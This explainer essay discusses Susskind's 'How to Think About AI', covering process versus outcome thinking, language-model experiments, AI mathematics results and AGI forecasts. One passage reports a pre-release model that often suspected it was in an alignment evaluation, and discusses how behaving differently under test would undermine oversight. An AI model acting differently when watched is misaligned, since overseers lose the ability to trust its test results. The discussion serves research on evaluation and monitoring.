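# Richard Susskind's How to Think About AI: judging AI by how it works or by what it achieves

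## The book and its distinction between process and outcome

*How to Think About AI: A Guide for the Perplexed* is a short general introduction to artificial intelligence by Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology. Oxford University Press published it in March 2025. Susskind holds that many people who argue about AI are answering different questions without noticing. Those he calls process-thinkers ask how a system works, while outcome-thinkers ask what it achieves. He argues that confusing the two questions leads intelligent people to dismiss what AI can do. According to a brief review in Publishers Weekly, *How to Think About AI* (2025), he considers the difference crucial to understanding AI's history and direction.

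Much of the recent argument concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers tune these parameters on an enormous body of text until the model predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. The model writes by predicting one piece, adding it to the text and predicting again.

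Susskind came to AI through law, long before ChatGPT. ABA Journal's *Perplexed about AI?* reports that he studied law at Glasgow, did a doctorate on AI and law at Oxford in the mid-1980s, and became technology adviser to the Lord Chief Justice of England and Wales in 1998. AI researchers in the 1980s put their hopes in expert systems, programs in which engineers wrote down a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules, so that a user could follow the steps from the facts of a case to the answer. Susskind and the lawyer Phillip Capper built one for latent damage, the part of English law that sets how long people have to sue over a hidden defect, and published it with an accompanying book in 1988.

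Susskind extended the subject beyond law in *The Future of the Professions* (2015), which he wrote with his son Daniel Susskind, an economist. In their lecture *What will happen when Artificial Intelligence and the Internet meet the Professions?*, Susskind and Susskind (2017) described two futures. The first was a more efficient version of the existing professions. In the second, which they expected in the long run, "increasingly capable systems" gradually replace the professionals.

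Susskind's *How To Think About AI* (2025) has five parts, on understanding AI, thinking about it differently, making it work, confronting its risks and contemplating the future. Chapter 3, the seven-page opening of part two, covers the distinction between process and outcome. In *Susskind, R.: How to Think About AI*, a review in a Czech law and technology journal, Mlčáková (2025) calls this distinction the unifying idea of all of part two. That part includes the AI fallacy, Susskind's name for the mistaken belief that a machine must work as humans do to perform as well as they do. Susskind also defines artificial general intelligence by its outputs, which reflects the same preference for results.

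### What the two terms mean

Process-thinking judges a system by how it works, which covers its architecture, its methods and whether they resemble human thought. Outcome-thinking judges a system, or a profession, by the results it delivers. For example, a process-thinker would ask whether a program that drafts leases understands what a tenant is, while an outcome-thinker would ask whether its leases are legally sound.

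The terms apply to both machines and professions. For a machine, "process" means training data, algorithms and network layers. For a profession, it means the way a doctor or lawyer works now. So a barrister attached to the courtroom and a linguist who doubts that ChatGPT grasps grammar both count as process-thinkers. In a review also titled *How to Think About AI*, Morrison finds the distinction the most useful idea in the book and illustrates it with a patient, who cares less about the doctor and the medicine than about getting better.

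Being interested in a question is also different from using it as a test. *Richard Susskind on AI for Lawyers*, a review in the online legal research journal LLRX, describes process-thinkers as interested in how complex systems work and outcome-thinkers as interested in the results those systems bring. These interests don't conflict, since an engineer can study both a model's internals and its error rate. People go wrong when they take the answer to one question as the answer to the other, for instance by reasoning that a program which merely predicts text cannot draft a contract.

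Technical expertise doesn't determine whether someone is a process-thinker or an outcome-thinker. Susskind has built an AI system, yet Morrison classes him as an outcome-thinker. In *How to Think About AI*, a review for the Law Gazette, Cross guesses that most of the paper's lawyer readers are process-thinkers, though not because they love computing. They know a little about the technology, that generative AI is glorified text prediction, and use it to justify the conclusion they prefer.

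Outcome-thinking also differs from optimism, because a person can focus only on results and still dread them. In a passage from the chapter on risk that Botsford quotes in *Book review*, Susskind writes that the problems AI might cause leave him "sometimes even scared". Cross explicitly separates outcome-thinking from AI evangelism and describes it as a way of weighing risks against benefits. LLRX's reviewer blurs this distinction by presenting outcome-thinkers as the pragmatists who attend to practical benefits.

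The contrast between present and future is harder to separate from the one between process and outcome, because Susskind cares so much about the future. Oxford Martin School's *Book talk* (2025) reports his view that technologies nobody has yet invented will matter more in the 2030s than today's tools. Cross, too, links process-thinking to the danger of regulating only the technology of the day. But Susskind has a separate name, technological myopia, for judging a technology's long-term potential by the limits of its current version. Claims about process can also concern the future. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky, who said in 2023 that one alleged defect of language models "can't be modified", which is a prediction about every future model of the type. Outcome-thinking can equally be about the present, as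 when Susskind, in a line Morrison quotes, points to productivity gains that AI is already securing.

### Chomsky and Kissinger

Susskind's main examples are two newspaper essays from early 2023. In "The False Promise of ChatGPT", published in the New York Times that March, Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull described ChatGPT as a statistical engine that takes in huge quantities of text and extrapolates the most likely reply. A child, they said, acquires a grammar from very little data. They argued that intelligence consists in explaining things. An explanation gives the cause of an apple's fall and rules out what could not happen, which is more than reporting the fall or predicting the next one. In their view, a system of this design never produces such explanations, however good its predictions. They also thought it incapable of moral thought, but they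 accepted that such programs can help in narrow fields such as programming.

Less than two weeks earlier, the Wall Street Journal had published "ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution" by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. They compared the new technology's effect on human thought to that of printing. They argued that since the Enlightenment, science had built up knowledge in steps that other people could retrace. Generative AI gives answers without the steps, and nobody knows exactly how the model stores and retrieves what it has learned. They feared that people would stop questioning such answers and that power would become concentrated among those who controlled the machines.

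LLRX's reviewer boils the pair down to Kissinger praising AI "to the heavens" and Chomsky thinking it "basically worthless". Neither essay is that simple.

Chomsky clearly fits Susskind's label, because he judges ChatGPT by its method. But he was partly asking what would count as an explanation of human language, and OpenAI never offered ChatGPT as one. For a linguist who wants to know why human grammars take the forms they do, an explanation of the mechanism is the outcome that matters. ChatGPT's ability to write a good letter doesn't provide that explanation, just as a tide table can be accurate without containing anything about the moon. Susskind's diagnosis does apply where the essay moves from saying that ChatGPT is no theory of language to disdain for the product, because the product's usefulness is directly relevant there.

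Kissinger fits the distinction less neatly. His essay ranges from education to world politics, as an outcome-thinker's might, but he and his co-authors worry most about AI's opaque inner workings. They thought that even a reliably correct oracle would not be good enough, because a society that relied on it would understand less even as it knew more. Someone who cared only about results would have no such objection.

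The chapter's notes name several other people. C. P. Snow's *The Two Cultures* described scientists and literary intellectuals who could not talk to each other. It looks like the model for the "AI cultures" that *Richard Susskind*, Lyu's (2025) review for the Irish Mathematical Society, mentions in connection with Chomsky and Kissinger. Margaret Boden, a philosopher who used AI to study the mind, presumably belongs on the process side. Bill Gates presumably belongs on the outcome side, as do the British politicians Tony Blair and William Hague, who wrote a joint report on what AI could do for the country. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter is harder to place, because his 2018 article on the shallowness of Google Translate argued from outcome to process, using bad translations as evidence that the program understood nothing.

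### The test of impossible languages

In their essay, Chomsky and his co-authors made a claim that experiments can test, that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Linguists call a language impossible if its rules are of a kind that no human language uses and that, on their theory, no child would naturally acquire. A language that placed the plural marker exactly four words after the verb would be impossible, because human grammars build on phrases and don't count words. Chomsky and his co-authors reasoned that if a model learns both kinds of language equally well, its success with English doesn't help explain why people speak languages like English. Kallini and colleagues found that proponents of the claim that models can't distinguish the two kinds cited only one experimental paper, a 2020 study by Mitchell and Bowers of an older type of network.

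Kallini and colleagues took BabyLM, a collection of English text meant to resemble what a child encounters, and rewrote its sentences by rule to make a dozen impossible languages. In the most extreme, the words of every sentence come in random order. Others reorder the words by a fixed scheme that depends only on sentence length, shuffle them within small windows, or reverse all or part of the sentence. The mildest keep English word order but strip the ending from present-tense verbs and put a singular or plural marker four words, or four tokens (the word pieces a model works with), later. The researchers trained GPT-2 small, a model already old and tiny by 2024, from scratch five times on each language, then measured its perplexity on 10,000 test sentences. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better.

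Perplexity was lower for ordinary English than for every shuffled version throughout training. It was highest for random order, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local ones. The reversed and counting languages differed little from the control, so the team looked at the counting rules more closely. They measured the marker's surprisal, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the marker in context. Surprisal was lowest when the marker directly followed the verb, as an English ending does. The models also learned the counting rules, but less accurately. Finally, the team swapped internal signals between a singular and a plural sentence to trace how each model carried the information from subject to marker. All the models developed the same mechanism, but the one trained on the English-like rule developed it sooner. Kallini and colleagues suspected a built-in preference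 for information locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to be close together.

That refuted the unqualified version of Chomsky's claim, for one small model and one language. Later studies give less support to the general conclusion. *Anything Goes?* (2025) tested several language families and found that learning difficulty did not separate attested from impossible languages across them. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports that models often learned the impossible variant more easily than the real language. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that the important result is that models learn some impossible languages easily, and that their difficulty with random ones is no problem for Chomsky. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction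 between possible and impossible natural languages*, cite a critique by the linguist Tim Hunter, who objects that the original study never compared impossible languages with ones based on phrase structure. The objection is reasonable for the counting languages, since "directly after the verb" is also a rule about linear position.

On the other side, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again found that GPT-2 small learned natural language more efficiently than some impossible versions, while LSTMs, an older kind of network, showed little difference. If that holds up, the difference comes from GPT-2's newer architecture rather than from statistical learning in general. Futrell and Mahowald, who were both on the original team, reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that a model can be informative even if it can also learn impossible languages.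 They cite a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as fast and as accurately as real Italian, which makes it harder to use the test to tell humans from machines. They prefer to ask which languages are hard for models to learn, and why.

The newest study, *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), repeated the comparison on models with up to 14 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 small. The table shows the percentage by which perplexity was higher on each impossible language than on its English control.

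| Impossible language | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 91.8 | 39.3 |
| Fixed shuffle by length | 58.3 | 36.6 | 17.0 |
| Even-numbered words first | 30.3 | 15.0 | 10.1 |
| Partial reversal | 9.9 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| Marker four words late | 32.9 | 13.2 | 1.2 |

For the counting rule, the kind of case linguists care about most, the handicap has nearly disappeared, so Jia and colleagues say their results are closer to Chomsky's position than those of the small-model studies. But size can't be the only reason. Within the Qwen family, the gap for the fixed shuffle stayed at about 22 percent from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, and even the smallest Qwen model had a narrower gap than the Llama model six times its size. The large models had also trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text before Jia and colleagues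 fine-tuned them on altered text. They could use the English they had already learned and needed only to work out the scrambling, whereas the child in Chomsky's argument starts without a language.

The essay's claim is false as worded, because at least one model learns English more easily than scrambled English. The weaker claim, that language models readily learn grammars outside the human range, looks better supported in late 2026 than it did in 2024. ChatGPT's usefulness is not evidence for or against either claim, so a list of achievements can't answer this question about process.

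### Whether the book takes sides

Reviewers disagree about whether Susskind favours one of the two views. Lyu writes that Susskind calls neither view right or wrong and finds both useful. Mlčáková complains that his sympathies are very evident throughout the book, and gives process and outcome as her example. Lyu partly supports her reading a paragraph later, when he describes Susskind as urging readers to judge AI by performance and outcomes.

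Susskind's own words support Mlčáková. Morrison quotes a sentence from the book saying that what AI systems do is "of paramount concern, rather than how they do it". Morrison doesn't give the context, but the line agrees with *AI, work and ‘outcome-thinking’* (Susskind, 2018), written seven years earlier, in which Susskind called outcome-thinking a mind-set he was encouraging. The word "paramount" puts the question of what AI does first without dismissing the question of how it does it, which may be what Lyu was responding to. Still, Susskind takes a side in the dispute he is sorting out, and when he calls people process-thinkers, he usually goes on to say what they have missed.

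## Whether AI can be judged by its results alone

Susskind's preference for results rests on an argument he made well before ChatGPT. People who consult a professional want a result, and machines can reach the same result by methods unlike the professional's. So an unfamiliar method is no evidence that a machine can't do the work, and people should judge it by how well it performs.

He supports the first premise mainly with examples. In his 2018 article on outcome-thinking, Susskind recalls telling two thousand neurosurgeons that patients really want health, not neurosurgeons. He also imagines an affordable vaccine that prevents all cancers, and suspects that society would not hold it back to protect oncologists' livelihoods, however admirable their work. He thinks professionals who reply that clients will always need a trusted human adviser are confusing means with ends.

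Susskind can support the second premise with examples of working systems. Susskind and Susskind (2018), in *The Future of the Professions*, a lecture that shares its title with their book, describe a Stanford program that identifies cancerous skin lesions from photographs as accurately as leading dermatologists. It relies on patterns in 129,450 past cases, more than any doctor sees in a lifetime, and is not designed to copy a doctor's reasoning. Another program, which has no legal knowledge, predicts the decisions of the US Supreme Court about as well as leading legal scholars do.

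People who deny the second premise commit the AI fallacy, which is Susskind's name for the step from "it doesn't think as we do" to "it can't do what we do". Exposing the fallacy removes an objection but doesn't show that any particular system is good. Someone who accepts that a lease-drafting program might be competent still has to read the leases. Susskind's criticism is also narrow enough to allow some judgments based on a system's method. Anyone who knows that a model has no access to today's news can conclude, without testing it, that it can't report this morning's election result.

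### Chess and Hubert Dreyfus

In the 1980s, Susskind himself made the mistake of assuming that a machine must work the way human experts do. He and other builders of expert systems got their rules by asking specialists how they solved problems. A chess champion would have offered a few tips and then appealed to intuition. The builders reasoned that if experts can't explain how they do something, nobody can write instructions for a machine to do it, so they concluded that a computer could not beat the world champion.

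In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It could consider up to 330 million moves a second, while a great human player explores perhaps 100 in a turn. Patrick Winston, an early AI researcher, told the Susskinds that "there are lots of ways of being smart that aren't smart like us". Daniel Susskind (2026), in *Economics and Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term "Pragmatist Revolution" for the change that followed, in which engineers stopped copying people and judged machines by how well they did a task. Kasparov (2017) came to a similar view, writing that Deep Blue played chess very well without understanding it or even knowing it was playing. By 2023, according to Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines?*, the world's strongest human player had no practical chance against a free program on a phone.

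In a 1965 report, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus correctly noted that a ten-year-old novice had beaten an early chess program. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can’t do (but we might do with it)*, trace a popular story to this remark. The story, usually told to show that Dreyfus was wrong about computers, is that he declared no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess and then lost to one himself. He did lose to a program at MIT in 1967, but he accepted that computers could play chess in principle. He also listed chess among "uncomputable games", and Martin and Williams reconstruct his reasons.

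A program can choose its moves by tracing every line of play to the end. No computer can do this for chess, which the engineer Claude Shannon estimated has at least 10¹²⁰ possible games. Some games have a mathematical shortcut. In nim, two players take turns removing any number of matches from one of several rows, and whoever takes the last match wins. A computer at the 1951 Festival of Britain played nim by writing the size of each row in binary and adding the columns without carrying, so that two ones make zero. A player who can leave a total of zero after every turn wins. With rows of 3, 4 and 5 matches (011, 100 and 101), the total is 010. Taking two matches from the first row leaves 001, 100 and 101, which total 000. This method is provably perfect, though few casual players use it.

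Dreyfus saw no such shortcut for chess. Programs would have to rely on rules of thumb, such as not giving up a queen for a pawn, to discard unpromising moves. He argued that experts know when to break these rules but can't put that knowledge into further rules, so he expected programs built on such rules to stall.

He may well have been right about experts, but his pessimism about machines also assumed that a program could get an expert's skill only from rules the expert could state. Deep Blue drew on records of expert play instead, which complicates the Susskinds' emphasis on sheer speed. IBM had stored 700,000 grandmaster games in its memory. When a position had come up before, the program favoured moves that strong players had won with, and it sometimes played such a move without calculating ahead. Its method was unlike Kasparov's, but it depended on human play, much as language models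 depend on human writing.

### Quasi-judgment and the other "quasi-" terms

Professionals often talk about judgment as chess players talked about intuition. They can't fully explain it, so they infer that no machine could have it. Susskind and Susskind ask instead what problem judgment solves. Their research suggests that clients ask for it when they are uncertain, either because the facts are unclear or because the clients lack the knowledge to interpret them. Susskind and Susskind therefore ask whether a machine could handle uncertainty better than a person, and they think that in many cases it could.

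*How to Think About AI* uses the terms quasi-judgment, quasi-empathy and quasi-creativity for machine performance that serves the purpose of a human capacity without sharing its inner nature. Lyu reports that Susskind wants new words because old ones, such as "hallucination" for a machine's errors, mislead people. Lyu's example of quasi-empathy is a chatbot that may feel nothing but can still give real comfort to someone in distress. The LLRX reviewer was persuaded that the machine versions can be better than the human ones in several ways.

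The prefix "quasi" lets people discuss what a machine does without first agreeing on what judgment or empathy is. But calling a machine's creativity "quasi" also implies that real creativity works differently inside, which is a claim about process. Someone who cared only about results wouldn't need the prefix. After OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, the mathematician Roman Sauer, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), called two of the solutions "deeply creative", without adding "quasi". Both used one of Sauer's own favourite techniques, on two very different problems.

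Susskind also uses the term "quasi-consciousness." According to Mlčáková, he doubts that comparing human consciousness with a machine's is appropriate and prefers a separate term. Assessing AI by its results works less well for consciousness than for judgment. A client can name the purpose that judgment serves, so an observer can check whether a machine serves it too. Consciousness doesn't serve anyone in that way. Whether a machine can suffer is a question about its inner nature, which a record of its achievements doesn't answer.

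### Misjudging what machines can do

People can accept that machines work differently and still misjudge their performance. Susskind uses the term "irrational rejectionism" for dismissing a system without having tried it, and so without any results to judge. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, quotes a passage from the book in which he is amazed at how many critics of ChatGPT have never used it. Critics with technological myopia have seen some results but assume that AI can't do better.

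Enthusiasts make mistakes too. Ethics Unwrapped sets Susskind's list beside one from *AI Snake Oil*, a 2024 book by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The book's list includes the halo effect, in which a buyer judges an AI model by an irrelevant result, such as a win over a chess champion, and doesn't ask whether it can do the job the buyer needs.

Technological myopia is also hard to reconcile with judging by results, since future systems haven't produced any. A forecast that the next version will overcome a defect must rest on past trends or a view of how the technology works. In mathematics, at least, the trend has favoured Susskind. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that a few years ago people mocked leading models for being unable to multiply numbers reliably. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International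 Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

### Proofs as results

The first of the year's major results concerned a question that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Given *n* points in a plane, how many pairs can lie exactly one unit apart? Erdős conjectured that a suitably scaled grid comes close to the maximum, so the maximum grows barely faster than *n*. More exactly, for any positive number ε, the maximum should stay below *n* to the power 1 + ε once *n* is large enough. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture.

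According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, Will Sawin of Princeton put the gain at roughly 1 percent more pairs for each doubling of the number of points. Compounded, that multiplies the count by about *n* to the power 0.014, since 2 to that power is about 1.01. This small gain is enough to disprove Erdős's conjecture, which ruled out any fixed gain in the exponent. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, which the mathematicians involved had considered far-fetched for a problem about points in a plane. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof and shortened it.

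One of them, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. His first reaction illustrates process-thinking. He first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and wondered whether it would soon be "all over for mathematicians". He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it, because patience and trial and error might produce a disproof, whereas a proof would have required "deep insight".

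Later results are less reassuring. On October 6 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, in *On mass-produced math* (2026), counted only 78 of these as counterexamples. djbinder found that 32 of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in papers were resolved in the six months to early December, more than from 1992 to 2025. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

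Mathematical proofs suit outcome-thinking unusually well, because a proof itself contains the evidence that it is correct. Each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so anyone can check the proof without knowing who or what found it. If someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check it. A proof of a general statement also covers every case, including cases nobody has examined.

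Mathematics can tolerate a high failure rate because checking separates the successes from the failures. OpenAI's model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9 percent, a success rate that would be alarming in a surgeon. By October 10, checking had led to the withdrawal of three of the released proofs and repairs to fourteen others. Lean can't confirm that a formal statement matches the original problem, so people still have to do that. Leech and colleagues reported that 42 percent of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet made this comparison.

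### When understanding is the result

Mathematicians also provide the best challenge to the first premise, because many of them want a proof to do more than show that a statement is true. The Decoder reports that Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, thinks AI systems now produce and verify proofs faster than people can understand and build on them, which he calls "proof indigestion". He considers a solution complete when someone can give a talk about it and answer questions.

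STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted something similar for 2027. Its program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Every submission must therefore include a video in which an author explains the work. If two papers contained the same correct theorem, the conference could reject one because its authors could not explain it.

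There is also a practical case for keeping human understanding central. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do new things with them, some of practical value. Aaronson adds that this is a reason only for people who don't want to leave the understanding to AI too.

Susskind could fairly reply that understanding is another outcome, but this weakens his premise that people want outcomes. If anything a person wants counts as an outcome, the premise is true by definition and no longer shows that a professional's current way of working is dispensable. It shows this only where someone can have the result without the process, as when a patient can be healthy without surgery. Nobody can understand a proof without working through its ideas. Quasi-empathy has the same difficulty, since a grieving person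 may want sympathy from someone who actually feels it.

In a 2018 article, Susskind concedes three limits, which he calls peripheral. Some ways of working might be valuable in themselves, though he struggles to think of any. Clients may not know what they need. A new method also has to be sustainable, so society may have to keep some of the old system to supply the new one. This last limit looks more than peripheral for systems that learn from human work. Deep Blue, for example, relied on stored games that grandmasters had played.

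### What a test record can show

Even people who want only the result need to know whether the next one will be good, and past results can show that only up to a point. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 percent and 300 trials, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

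If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. Small failure rates matter when a system has many users, because even a 1 percent rate means 10,000 failures in a million uses. According to a Prospect article on three sceptical AI researchers, a system that performs well 99 percent of the time can still fail catastrophically when driving a car.

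No hospital tests a surgeon 300,000 times. Patients accept a shorter record partly because surgeons are human, and people know from long experience with humans how skill carries over from one case to the next and what mistakes to expect. This is knowledge about process, and Susskind's second premise makes it harder to apply to machines, because the less a system works like a person, the less anyone can infer from experience with people. An unfamiliar method is a reason to ask for more testing, though it isn't evidence of incapacity.

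*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) compares small neural networks that have the same output but differ inside. Each network draws a single picture, such as a skull, by taking the coordinates of each point and returning its colour. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website whose visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained other networks to draw the same pictures. They used gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts a network's numbers step by step to reduce its error.

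The bred and trained networks produced matching pictures, but in the bred networks a single connection often controlled a meaningful feature, so that changing it might open the skull's mouth. Similar changes to the trained networks distorted the picture haphazardly. Kumar and colleagues call this internal disorder "fractured entangled representation" and suspect that it limits how well large models generalise and learn. That is still a hypothesis, since the experiment used tiny networks that each draw one picture. But the experiment does show that two systems with identical results can respond very differently to changes in their connections.

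Language models pose a further problem because they may recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This doesn't show that the model behaved better as a result. But if a model does behave differently when it suspects a test, even 300,000 successful trials show only how it behaves under test, and more trials of the same kind won't help. Investigators then need evidence about how the model reaches its decisions. Monitoring of AI agents already uses some evidence of this kind, as a second model typically reviews an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions.

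### Demands that AI explain itself

Worries like these lead many people to insist that AI explain its decisions. Mlčáková lists this demand among the confusions that Susskind describes, and groups it with the AI fallacy. The chess story suggests why, since Kasparov couldn't fully explain his play either, and nobody thought less of it because of that. People who require a full explanation from a machine before crediting it with skill are holding it to a standard that human experts don't meet.

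Judging AI by its results answers the sceptic who thinks that a system nobody can explain can't be any good. Some people affected by a decision can also get what they need without knowing how the system works. Susskind's notes recommend *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018) by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who propose telling people what would have changed the outcome. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have granted the loan if the applicant had earned £5,000 more. The bank can find this out by changing the system's inputs and checking the outputs.

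In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish explaining an opaque system's decisions from justifying them. In medicine, a treatment can be justified without being explained. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because it worked. Unlike aspirin, however, an AI system may be able to recognise when it is being tested and behave differently, so its test results may not show how it will behave in use.

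Susskind's position is therefore less useful to a tester who wonders whether a model will behave in use as it did in the laboratory. The model's own explanation might not help either, because it is another output and could be wrong. The tester needs independent evidence of how the model works. The comparison with Kasparov also doesn't help a mathematician who wants to know why a theorem is true, because the explanation is the result the mathematician wants.

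## Artificial general intelligence and AI risk in the book

Susskind also prefers to judge future AI by what it achieves. In *How to Think About AI*, he presents several hypotheses about AI's future and asks readers to prepare for one of them, artificial general intelligence (AGI).

### Five hypotheses or six

Susskind went through the hypotheses again in a London talk, which the legal services company Axiom wrote up in *The Legal Profession Isn’t Ready for What's Coming* (2026). On the hype hypothesis, AI's limitations keep it from spreading, the bubble bursts and people go back to working as before. Under "GenAI+", today's generative systems become reliable enough to need little supervision, but progress stops about there. The AGI hypothesis is that machines will match human performance across all cognitive tasks. Under the superintelligence hypothesis, they exceed it and start designing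 their own successors, each generation more capable than the last. Susskind uses "singularity" to mean that people merge with machines by extending their minds digitally, though other writers use the word for runaway technological progress in general.

Mlčáková writes that the book has six hypotheses but names only these five, and Morrison lists the same five. According to The Critic's review, *Is the future bright?* (2025), Susskind is unhappy with all five and turns to a sixth, "AI Evolution", which leads towards AI taking over from humans. Marr's interview article, *AI Could Reshape Humanity And We Have No Plan For It* (2025), reports that Susskind credits the idea to cosmologists such as Martin Rees. The argument is that the universe is 13.8 billion years old and humans have existed for a couple of hundred thousand years, so perhaps their only contribution to the cosmos will be creating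 a greater intelligence that replaces them. In the 2026 talk, Susskind described a "replacement hypothesis" in almost the same terms. The book therefore does contain six hypotheses, and "replacement" looks like a new name for the sixth.

Several of the six could come true together. AGI could arrive and lead to superintelligence, which could lead to either merger or replacement. Only hype and GenAI+ predict that progress will stall, and the mathematical results of 2026 count against both. Superintelligence has less direct support. Susskind's evidence in the talk was Anthropic's statement that AI wrote nearly all the code in recent versions of Claude. That suggests AI is speeding up its own development, but writing code is only part of designing a better system, and people may still decide what to build.

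He also argues from computing power, telling Marr that the computing resource available to train AI doubles every six months. That makes twenty doublings in a decade, which the interview gives as a billion-fold increase, but 2²⁰ is about a million. A note in the book mentions evidence that the doubling time may be lengthening to ten months, which would make twelve doublings in a decade and an increase of about 4,000 times. Computing power is also a strange basis for an outcome-thinker's forecast, because it is an input, and these figures don't show how much capability developers get from it.

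### AGI as a matter of definition

In the talk, Susskind said that AGI would match the outcomes and outputs of human thought without replicating the way humans think. This is one of several definitions of AGI. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, complains that definitions are "all over the map", with some requiring only economically relevant skills and others requiring a new transhuman form of life.

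Researchers at Google DeepMind made much the same choice as Susskind before his book came out. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues argued that a definition should focus on capabilities, not processes, so a system wouldn't have to think like a human or be conscious to qualify. They graded AGI by comparing its performance with people's. An "emerging" AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of mental tasks. A "competent" one reaches the median of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one beats everybody. They rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as "emerging". On this scale, when AGI will arrive depends on which level one means.

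Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), define AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use the structure of the human mind as their guide, dividing cognition into ten abilities based on a theory that psychologists built from decades of human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

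The two definitions treat memory differently. Developers can make up for a model's inability to learn from one conversation to the next by giving it written notes to consult. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a workaround that hides a missing ability. An outcome-thinker would accept the notes if they let the system recall what the client said last month. But the missing ability might affect results in a job that takes people a year to learn, because notes may be a poor substitute for practice. Hendrycks and colleagues are only partly process-thinkers. They chose what to test by looking at how human minds work, which Susskind's definition doesn't require, but they too score performance and don't care how a model works internally.

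### "What-if-AGI?" thinking

Susskind wants governments and businesses to imagine that AGI exists and work out what they would need. Lyu gives some of the questions they would face: what rules would apply, how people would share the wealth AGI creates, and what jobs would be left. Morrison quotes Susskind as writing, "We should plan for AGI arriving between 2030 and 2035". Lyu calls this a warning rather than a prediction, and Marr confirms that Susskind isn't certain AGI will arrive in those years but thinks it likely enough to justify serious preparation.

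A planning assumption can be sensible even if it turns out to be wrong. A town may build flood defences for a river level it doesn't expect to see this decade, but it needs some idea of how likely the flood is to decide how much to spend. "What-if-AGI?" thinking likewise requires an estimate of how likely AGI is. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 5 percent might commission a study, while someone who puts it at 80 percent might redesign the tax system.

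The assumption also easily turns into a forecast. Susskind himself writes that "failing to look squarely at AGI as a probable future would be unforgivable", and calling AGI "probable" is a forecast. Martin (2025), in *When asking "What if AGI…?" is essential planning for lawyers*, starts by saying that the question isn't about predicting the future, but by the end says the question is whether a firm will help shape the change, not whether AGI will reshape legal practice.

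Several other forecasts overlap with Susskind's window. Fortune (2025) reported in April on a Google DeepMind safety paper that described human-level AI as plausible by 2030, along with experts' objections that AGI was too vague to evaluate properly. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* gives a range starting in 2030. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave an earlier date than he had before in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and the researcher Ege Erdil gave a later one in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

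| Source | Milestone | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Susskind | Human performance on all cognitive tasks | Plan for 2030–2035 |
| Google DeepMind, in Fortune | Human-level AI | Plausibly by 2030 |
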